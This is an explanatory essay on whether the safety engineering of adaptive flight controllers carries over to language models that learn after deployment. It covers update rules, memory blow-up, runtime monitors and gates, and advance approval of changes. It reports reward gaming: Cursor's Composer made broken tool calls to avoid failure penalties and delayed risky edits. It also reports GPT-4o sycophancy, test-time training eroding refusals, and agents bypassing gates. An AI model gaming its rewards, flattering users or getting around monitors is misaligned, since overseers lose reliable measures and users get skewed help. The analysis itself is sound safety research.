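SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly developing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for use alongside DO-178C. Their working group limited the first edition to models trained offline, so it would not give developers a way to certify software that learns in service. In March 2024 EASA said that the standard was still in progress and that the agency would draw on it when completing its own guidance. EASA's September 2026 conference paper does not mention the standard.

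### Civil and military use

Jacklin wrote in 2008 that no authority had certified an adaptive flight controller for civil use, and there is no public sign that any has done so since.

The first certified uses of AI in European aircraft are likely to be much more modest than an adaptive controller. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* lists systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both support the crew's decisions and do not move the control surfaces. They could give regulators experience with learning assurance, but experience with a fixed warning system would answer few questions about a controller that changes its own gains.

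Military use began much earlier. Wilkinson and colleagues cite both Boeing's Joint Direct Attack Munition (a guided bomb) and a Rockwell Collins demonstration in which an adaptive controller flew and landed a small unmanned F/A-18 with a damaged wing.

These cases show that adaptive control can be good enough for a manufacturer to build and an armed force to buy, but they are weak precedents for an airliner. Armed forces approve their own weapons and aircraft, and Jacklin notes that in restricted airspace they may tolerate some failures that would be unacceptable in civil aviation. A bomb also carries no people. It flies only once, so its controller has little time to drift and nothing it learns affects a later flight.

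### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem because manufacturers want to improve AI software after it reaches hospitals. Normally, a significant change to a medical device needs a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the agency could instead approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

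A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. If a later update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats, and it expects hospitals to adopt new sensors. Its plan might allow retraining on recordings from those sensors. Each new version would have to detect at least 95 per cent of the irregular heartbeats in a separate set of 2,000 recordings, with no more false alarms than the current version. If a new version failed, the hospitals would keep the current one. The company could not use the plan to make the software diagnose a different disease, because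 changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The FDA does not exclude continuous learning from predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer may propose updates that the software installs automatically, and may let devices at different hospitals diverge to suit local patients. But the FDA expects each planned change to be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. This is much easier for a model that retrains every few months than for one that changes after every patient, which would need an automatic acceptance test for every update.

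Such tests are even harder in flight control. The F-15's network could update its weights 80 times a second, leaving 12.5 milliseconds to test each update. Engineers also have no test set for an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail, whereas the heartbeat company can build its test set in advance because doctors can label the recordings.

A version of the FDA's approach could work for slower learning, such as the batch updates to the inner layers in deep model reference adaptive control. A plan could set the test that each update must pass, limit how much the output may change, and require the drone to keep the old layers if the new ones fail. The outer weights, which change continually, would need another kind of approval.

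For those fast changes, a regulator would have to approve the adaptation law and the permitted range of weights once, before the first flight. The developer would then need evidence that every path the weights could take through that range is safe. Wilkinson and colleagues found that nobody yet knew how to produce complete evidence of this kind.

The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the FDA's plans. Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, if the provider specified them in the original one. EASA's proposal implements a different section of the Act, so Article 43 does not by itself give aircraft makers the same option.

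## What carries over to AI models that keep learning after deployment?

Some recent language models update their weights by the product of a step size, an error and an input, much as the F-15's network did, and they can become unstable for similar reasons. The mathematics of adaptive control therefore carries over fairly well, but most of its safety arguments do not, because they rely on a model of the physical system and a way to measure whether it is safe, and these are seldom available for a language model. The practices that transfer best, such as limiting what a system is permitted to do and keeping an earlier version to return to, need neither.

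### Models that change while in use

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most language models are frozen, but developers can let one keep changing in several ways.

In test-time training, the model updates some of its weights on the text it has just received. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts each token of a long document and adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error. This compresses the document into the weights, so the model does not have to search the whole text again for every new token. The 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times as fast as a standard one on a text of 128,000 tokens.

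A fast-weight layer works on a smaller scale. It stores memory in a matrix of weights that changes as the model reads, while the weights around it stay frozen. One could equally call this matrix a hidden state, like the 16 values in RAPTOR.

Other models change in periodic steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its programming model, Composer. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model on them, tests the result and releases a new version as often as every five hours, keeping the model frozen between releases.

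### The delta rule

Many fast-weight layers use the delta rule, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces to Widrow and Hoff in 1960, two years after the MIT rule. The weights W change according to

W becomes W − h·(W·k − v)·kᵀ

Here k is an input called the key (k was a gain in earlier equations), v is the value the memory should return for that key, and h is the step size. W·k is what the memory returns now, so W·k − v is its error. The adaptation law in the one-state stability proof, dk/dt = g·e·x, where k is again the gain, has the same form.

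If the same key and value appear again, the error has changed to

new error = (1 − h·|k|²)·(old error)

With a key of length 1, a step of 0.5 halves the error each time. A step of 1.5 overshoots, so the error changes sign but still halves in size. A step of 2.5 multiplies the error by −1.5, so after ten repetitions it is about 58 times its original size. Mild overshooting can be useful. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that a layer can track a changing state, such as whether a switch is on or off, when h·|k|² is between 1 and 2.

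The safe step size depends on the size of the input, a weakness the MIT rule also had. A step of 0.5 works well for a key of length 1 but multiplies the error by −3.5 for a key of length 3.

One remedy is to scale every key to length 1, as in the layers that *KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyses. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) instead divides the step by the squared length of the input plus a constant. The F-15 team used almost the same formula to slow the network's learning during large movements. This comparison is an inference from the two equations, but it suggests that both fields have had to solve the same problem.

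Correcting one memory can also damage another. Suppose two keys of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the layer returns the right value for the first. Removing an error of 1 in the value for the second key then creates an error of 0.6 in the value for the first.

The similarity to flight control has limits. A fast-weight layer's output changes as soon as its weights do, whereas an aircraft takes time to respond, so the layer avoids many of the problems that delay causes in flight. But the surrounding network produces the key, the value and often the step size, so the error measures how well the layer stores what the network gave it rather than how close it comes to a response chosen by an engineer, as it would in flight control.

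### Forget gates and clipped updates

A forget gate multiplies the old memory by a factor slightly below 1 before each update. This is a form of leakage and has a similar drawback. With a repeated key of length 1, a step of 0.5 and a forget factor of 0.9, the memory settles at 91 per cent of the correct value. With a factor of 0.99, it settles at 99 per cent but takes about ten times as long to discard outdated information.

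Developers also clip updates, shrinking any that exceed a set size. Clipping resembles the parameter bounds in an adaptive controller, but it limits how much a weight changes per update rather than in total. If each update can change a weight by at most 0.01, 1,000 updates in the same direction can still change it by 10. A limit on the total distance from the original weights would be closer to projection, though someone would have to decide what distance is safe.

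Tandon and colleagues also reduced the risk of sudden large changes by averaging their model's updates over batches of about 1,000 tokens. They found that learning from one token at a time could easily produce an enormous update by chance.

### Growth that the training loss did not reveal

Zhang and colleagues describe a failure that resembles parameter drift. They studied Gated DeltaNet-2, a fast-weight layer that controls separately how much of each component of the key it uses when erasing old content. Its memory S changes according to

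S becomes (I − k·(b⊙k)ᵀ)·D·S + new content

where D holds the forget gates, b holds the erase gates, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The layer decides what to erase by reading along the direction b⊙k, but it makes the change along k. Because of this mismatch, erasing can make the memory larger.

When a key is split equally between two components, with erase gates of 0.8 and 0.45 and almost no forgetting, one step can enlarge the memory by up to 1.8 per cent. If later keys and gates happen to line up, this growth compounds, and at 1.8 per cent per token the memory would grow by a factor of 10³⁶ in about 4,800 tokens. Every step still passes the usual stability test, because none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1. Stability margins calculated with an adaptive controller's weights frozen can likewise miss growth that builds up as the weights change.

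This also happened in practice. With texts of 64,000 tokens, three of eight initial training runs failed, as did four of eight runs that applied the layer in later training. When the team replayed one failed run, the memory overflowed at token 52,736. It kept growing even when they blocked all new content after the first 64 tokens. Another run finished normally even though an entry in its memory had reached about 3 × 10³⁶, and the training loss showed little sign of the problem.

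Their replacement, KDA+, reads and changes the memory along matching directions, so erasing can never enlarge it. They prove that the memory grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens, so the limit on its size is ten times as high for a text 100 times as long. The failures they report happened during training, but fast weights follow the same equation when a trained model reads text, so a deployed model could presumably fail in the same way.

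Some designers of learning models now use control theory directly. *MDN* (2026) treats a fast-weight layer with momentum as a state-space system, a standard form in control engineering, to find when the layer is stable. *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift* (2025) uses Lyapunov analysis to set the learning rate of a model whose data keep changing, and compares the method to model reference adaptive control.

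*End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) explains why classical methods are hard to extend to deep models. A classical guarantee requires the error to respond to a correction with a lag of less than a quarter of a cycle at every frequency, and large nonlinear systems often violate this condition.

### Small errors and safe behaviour

Even if engineers proved that a language model's weights stay bounded and its prediction error stays small as it learns, the small error would mean only that the model predicts text well. On an aircraft, by contrast, a small tracking error means that the aircraft is moving roughly as its designer intended. A language model that has adapted to a forged invoice may predict every line of it accurately and still recommend paying it.

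Learning can weaken safety training even without harmful examples. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that several smaller models refused harmful requests less often after being updated on a user's request alone, although two larger models hardly changed.

Rewards based on users' reactions are closer to the behaviour developers want, but are still an imperfect measure. Composer sometimes calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring caught the second problem and that they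 changed the reward to stop it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a larger failure, in which an April 2025 update made GPT-4o so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept the behaviour in check.

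Similarly, the F-15's learning rule did not account for stability margin, but Bosworth could calculate the margin from flight data. Nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether advice is honest or an agent's plan is wise.

### Which engineering practices transfer?

The table covers language models and agents (models that can act by using software tools). The verdicts in the last column are inferences from the evidence discussed below, not results reported in the sources.

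| Practice | What it needs | Does a language model or agent supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few adapting parameters | A predictable link from each parameter to behaviour | Seldom |
| Bounded authority | A measurable limit on actions | Yes for permissions, but not for judgement |
| Stopping learning on an alarm | An error signal faster than the learning | For numerical faults and some slow updates |
| Logged weights | Storage and a way to interpret the record | Storage usually, interpretation seldom |
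| Return to a frozen version | An earlier version that still works | Usually |
| Monitor with a trusted backup | A plant model, a measurable safe set and a usable backup | Only in narrow tasks |
| Approval of changes in advance | Tests for every important behaviour | Partly, for periodic updates |

### Limiting the parameters and the permissions

Developers already restrict which weights can change. Tandon and colleagues update only one type of layer, in the last quarter of the network. They place a fixed layer beside each changing one, which protects what the model learned before release. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) changes only the query projections, which help determine which parts of the text the model attends to. It does this to save computation, because updating every parameter once would take as much computation as generating about 1.2 tokens for each token in the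 text.

These restrictions make learning more stable or require less computation, but they help much less with verification than Neural-Fly's 12 coefficients did. Each of those coefficients scaled a force that engineers could calculate. A quarter of a language model's layers probably contains hundreds of millions of weights, and their effects depend on the text and on one another. Even a single adapting weight would be hard to approve if nobody could predict how it would change the model's answers.

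Bounded authority transfers better because it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. An agent might be allowed to read a database but not change it, or to spend at most £50 without approval. Software outside the model can enforce both limits, however much the model learns. Nesti and colleagues used a comparable approach for their rover. When it is hard to write equations for every unsafe situation, they recommend a safety envelope, which sets simple limits on quantities such as speed and distance.

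Permissions cannot ensure that an agent uses its authority well, though. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups labelled "active", misunderstands the label and deletes the only copies from which the database could be restored. The agent has permission to run the deletion command, which is correctly written.

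The F-15's floating limiter could rely on a simple relation between the size of a command and the load on the airframe. Text has no such relation between size and effect, because adding "not" to an instruction is a small change that can reverse its meaning.

### Alarms, logs and frozen versions

An alarm can stop harmful learning only if it comes early enough. This looks feasible for numerical failures, because the computer could measure the size of a fast-weight memory at every token and stop updating the memory when it grew too large. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an alarm, but their results suggest it would work much better than watching the training loss.

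Alarms for bad behaviour are slower. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, and the problem became clear only on Sunday. That delay would be too long on an aircraft, but for a model that keeps learning it should be compared with the time between updates. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and a new version takes about five hours, so some feedback arrives before the next change. Test-time training, however, can update a model many times before the user has read the answer. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents work on longer tasks.

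Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used recorded weights to explain the F-15's roll oscillation. Zhang and colleagues similarly investigated a failed run by replaying it and blocking new content. Both investigations worked because the team had equations for the failure and a number that measured it. A complete record of a language model's weights would not be enough to explain why the model had become more flattering.

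A simpler use of logs is to establish which version of a model gave a particular answer. This is easy for a model released every five hours. For test-time training, it may take less storage to keep the starting weights and the text, then repeat the updates when needed, than to save every updated version. That would require exactly reproducible calculations and permission to keep text that may be private.

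Returning to a frozen version is probably the easiest practice to transfer. According to Antonelli and colleagues, test-time training normally resets a model's weights after each answer, so errors cannot build up over weeks as a controller's gains can during a long flight. OpenAI reduced the GPT-4o problem late on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

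Reverting to an earlier version is more likely to work for a language model than for a damaged aircraft, because a model that worked last week will usually still work today. But restoring the old weights does not recover deleted files or undo the effects of advice that somebody has already followed.

### Monitors and trusted backups

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when the Simplex safety argument would cover any source of proposed actions, including a language model. It proves that a safety guarantee can hold even if the model is retrained or replaced during operation, under three main conditions: the gate must allow the model only safe actions, a certified backup must be available, and the model must have no way around the gate.

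Checking each proposal separately may not satisfy the first condition, because the chance of accepting an unsafe one grows with the number of attempts. If a gate wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40 per cent after ten unsafe proposals and 92 per cent after 50. A model that keeps learning might also produce more of the kinds of proposal that pass. Wan and colleagues instead bound the chance that the permitted set contains any unsafe action, so the bound holds however many attempts the model makes.

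Risk still accumulates over time. The theorem limits the probability of an accident to the sum of the risks at every decision, plus the remaining risk in the backup and design. If each decision carries a risk of 0.1 per cent, 100 decisions contribute up to 10 per cent. After 1,000 decisions the limit reaches 100 per cent, so the theorem no longer guarantees any safety.

A second theorem deals with missing information. If two situations look alike but require different decisions, no gate can be both safe and useful:

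α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the allowed risk of permitting an unsafe action, β is how often the gate may fail to permit a useful one, and δ measures how much the gate's inputs differ between the two situations. Suppose an agent tries to delete a database that may be a test copy or the one customers use. If the gate's inputs are the same in both cases, δ is zero. A gate that permits deletion of the customer database at most 1 per cent of the time must then also block at least 99 per cent of the harmless deletions. Blocking fewer harmless deletions without permitting more harmful ones requires better information, such as labels that the agent cannot change.

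A backup is sometimes easier to provide in software than in flight, because an agent can often stop and ask a person, which an aircraft cannot do in mid-air. But stopping halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable, so the backup may have to finish or reverse the job. The no-bypass condition can also be difficult to meet if the agent is allowed to write and run its own programs, since one of them might reach the database by another route.

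### Proposals for foundation models

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data for many uses, and language models are the best-known example. In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed putting a Simplex layer around foundation models in vehicles, drones and robots in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. The model would help interpret the scene and plan, while a monitor determined whether its plans were still allowed to control the machine. They describe this as separating "capability" from "authority". If the monitor withdrew that authority, a verified controller would brake, hover or take some other cautious action.

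Methods from aviation transfer most directly to this setting because the machine obeys physical laws and engineers can measure its speed and distance from obstacles. But the monitor may depend on the neural network's description of the scene. If that description omits a pedestrian, the decision can be dangerous even if the logic is correct. Zheng and colleagues identify this gap. Their paper is a research agenda that supports the design with argument and earlier work and reports no new experiments.

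In June 2026, He and Yu proposed a different kind of check for agents that manage cloud computing systems. An agent submits a planned change with supporting evidence, and a panel of language models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, votes on the plan. A separate gate carries out the change only if it receives enough valid votes, and riskier changes face stricter requirements.

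In tests of a prototype on 500 scenarios inspired by real infrastructure, the panel reduced the share of unsafe changes approved to 0.3 per cent, from 18.5 per cent with a single model as validator. It added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

This is encouraging evidence that several reviewers can catch errors that one would miss, but it is weaker than a Simplex proof. The gate can verify that the required models voted, but not that they were right. If three validators each missed 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, all three would miss only 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent, but 18.5 per cent if they always made the same mistakes. He and Yu therefore require different types of model and estimate how closely their errors are related. They also left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results, and those may be the cases where a real operator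 most needs help.

Two other projects borrow the Simplex pattern. *GURU* (2026) applies it to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering work. Validated programs, such as a numerical solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm, serve as the backup, and a rules engine chooses between them and the agents. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses the same separation to test advice from language models in industry. An independent evaluator decides whether each proposed action is acceptable. The paper states that the benchmark does not inherit the formal guarantees of a Simplex system.

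### Approving changes to a model in advance

Composer's release cycle already resembles a change control plan. Each new version has to pass a set of tests before release, and a five-hour cycle leaves time to run them. An outside authority could in principle approve the training method, the tests and the limits on each update.

The GPT-4o case shows how such a plan could fail. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly wrong, but none of the release checks tested for excessive agreement with users, and OpenAI released the model. It has since said that it will add such a test and will block releases over concerns like these even when the measurements look good. To prevent the release, a plan approved in advance would have had to include that test or give the testers' doubts enough weight.

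Frequent updates create another risk, because small declines can add up. Suppose a plan compared each version only with the one before and allowed the score to fall by 0.5 per cent each time. With a release every five hours, the score could fall by about 16 per cent in a week without any version failing. A plan for a model that keeps learning should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference version.

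Zheng and colleagues argue that certifying a single version before deployment is poorly suited to systems that change. They suggest that when an updated component still meets the same interface contract, engineers may need to recheck only that component. This could work for a model that reports the distance to an obstacle within a stated error, but a requirement such as "give sensible advice" is much harder to write as a contract. For test-time training, a regulator would have to approve the learning rule for any text a user might supply, which is even harder than approving every path a flight controller's weights could take.

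### Does the comparison mislead?

Methods that block a learning system's unsafe actions require knowledge of how those actions affect safety. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that the environments of language-model agents don't meet this requirement, which is a strong reason to doubt that the methods carry over. An aircraft's pitching motion depends on a few measurable quantities, but the effect of an email depends on who reads it and what they do next.

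They still propose three separate runtime checks for an agent that controls a machine: whether the plan follows the user's intentions and the rules, whether the system may operate in its present surroundings, and whether the movement is physically safe. If each check fails at most 1 per cent of the time, the whole system fails at most 3 per cent of the time, even if the failures are related. But they list estimating those probabilities and maintaining the guarantees as conditions change as unsolved problems, and both are harder when the model keeps learning.

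A further objection is that turbulence does not change in response to a safety monitor, whereas a model trained on rewards can learn to exploit the way developers measure its performance, as Composer did. People may also try to manipulate what the model learns. Wan and colleagues' theorem partly answers this objection because it applies even when the model's actions are aimed at getting past the gate. The theorem does not help if the gate's definition of a safe action is wrong.

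The best reply is that a damaged aircraft also lacks a reliable plant model, safe region and backup. On this view, language models present an extreme version of a problem that adaptive control already faces, and what carries over is a list of conditions to check.

That reply is persuasive for an agent with a narrow job, reliable measurements and actions it can undo. It is much less persuasive for a general assistant that learns from its users, because its developers cannot yet specify what the monitor should measure.
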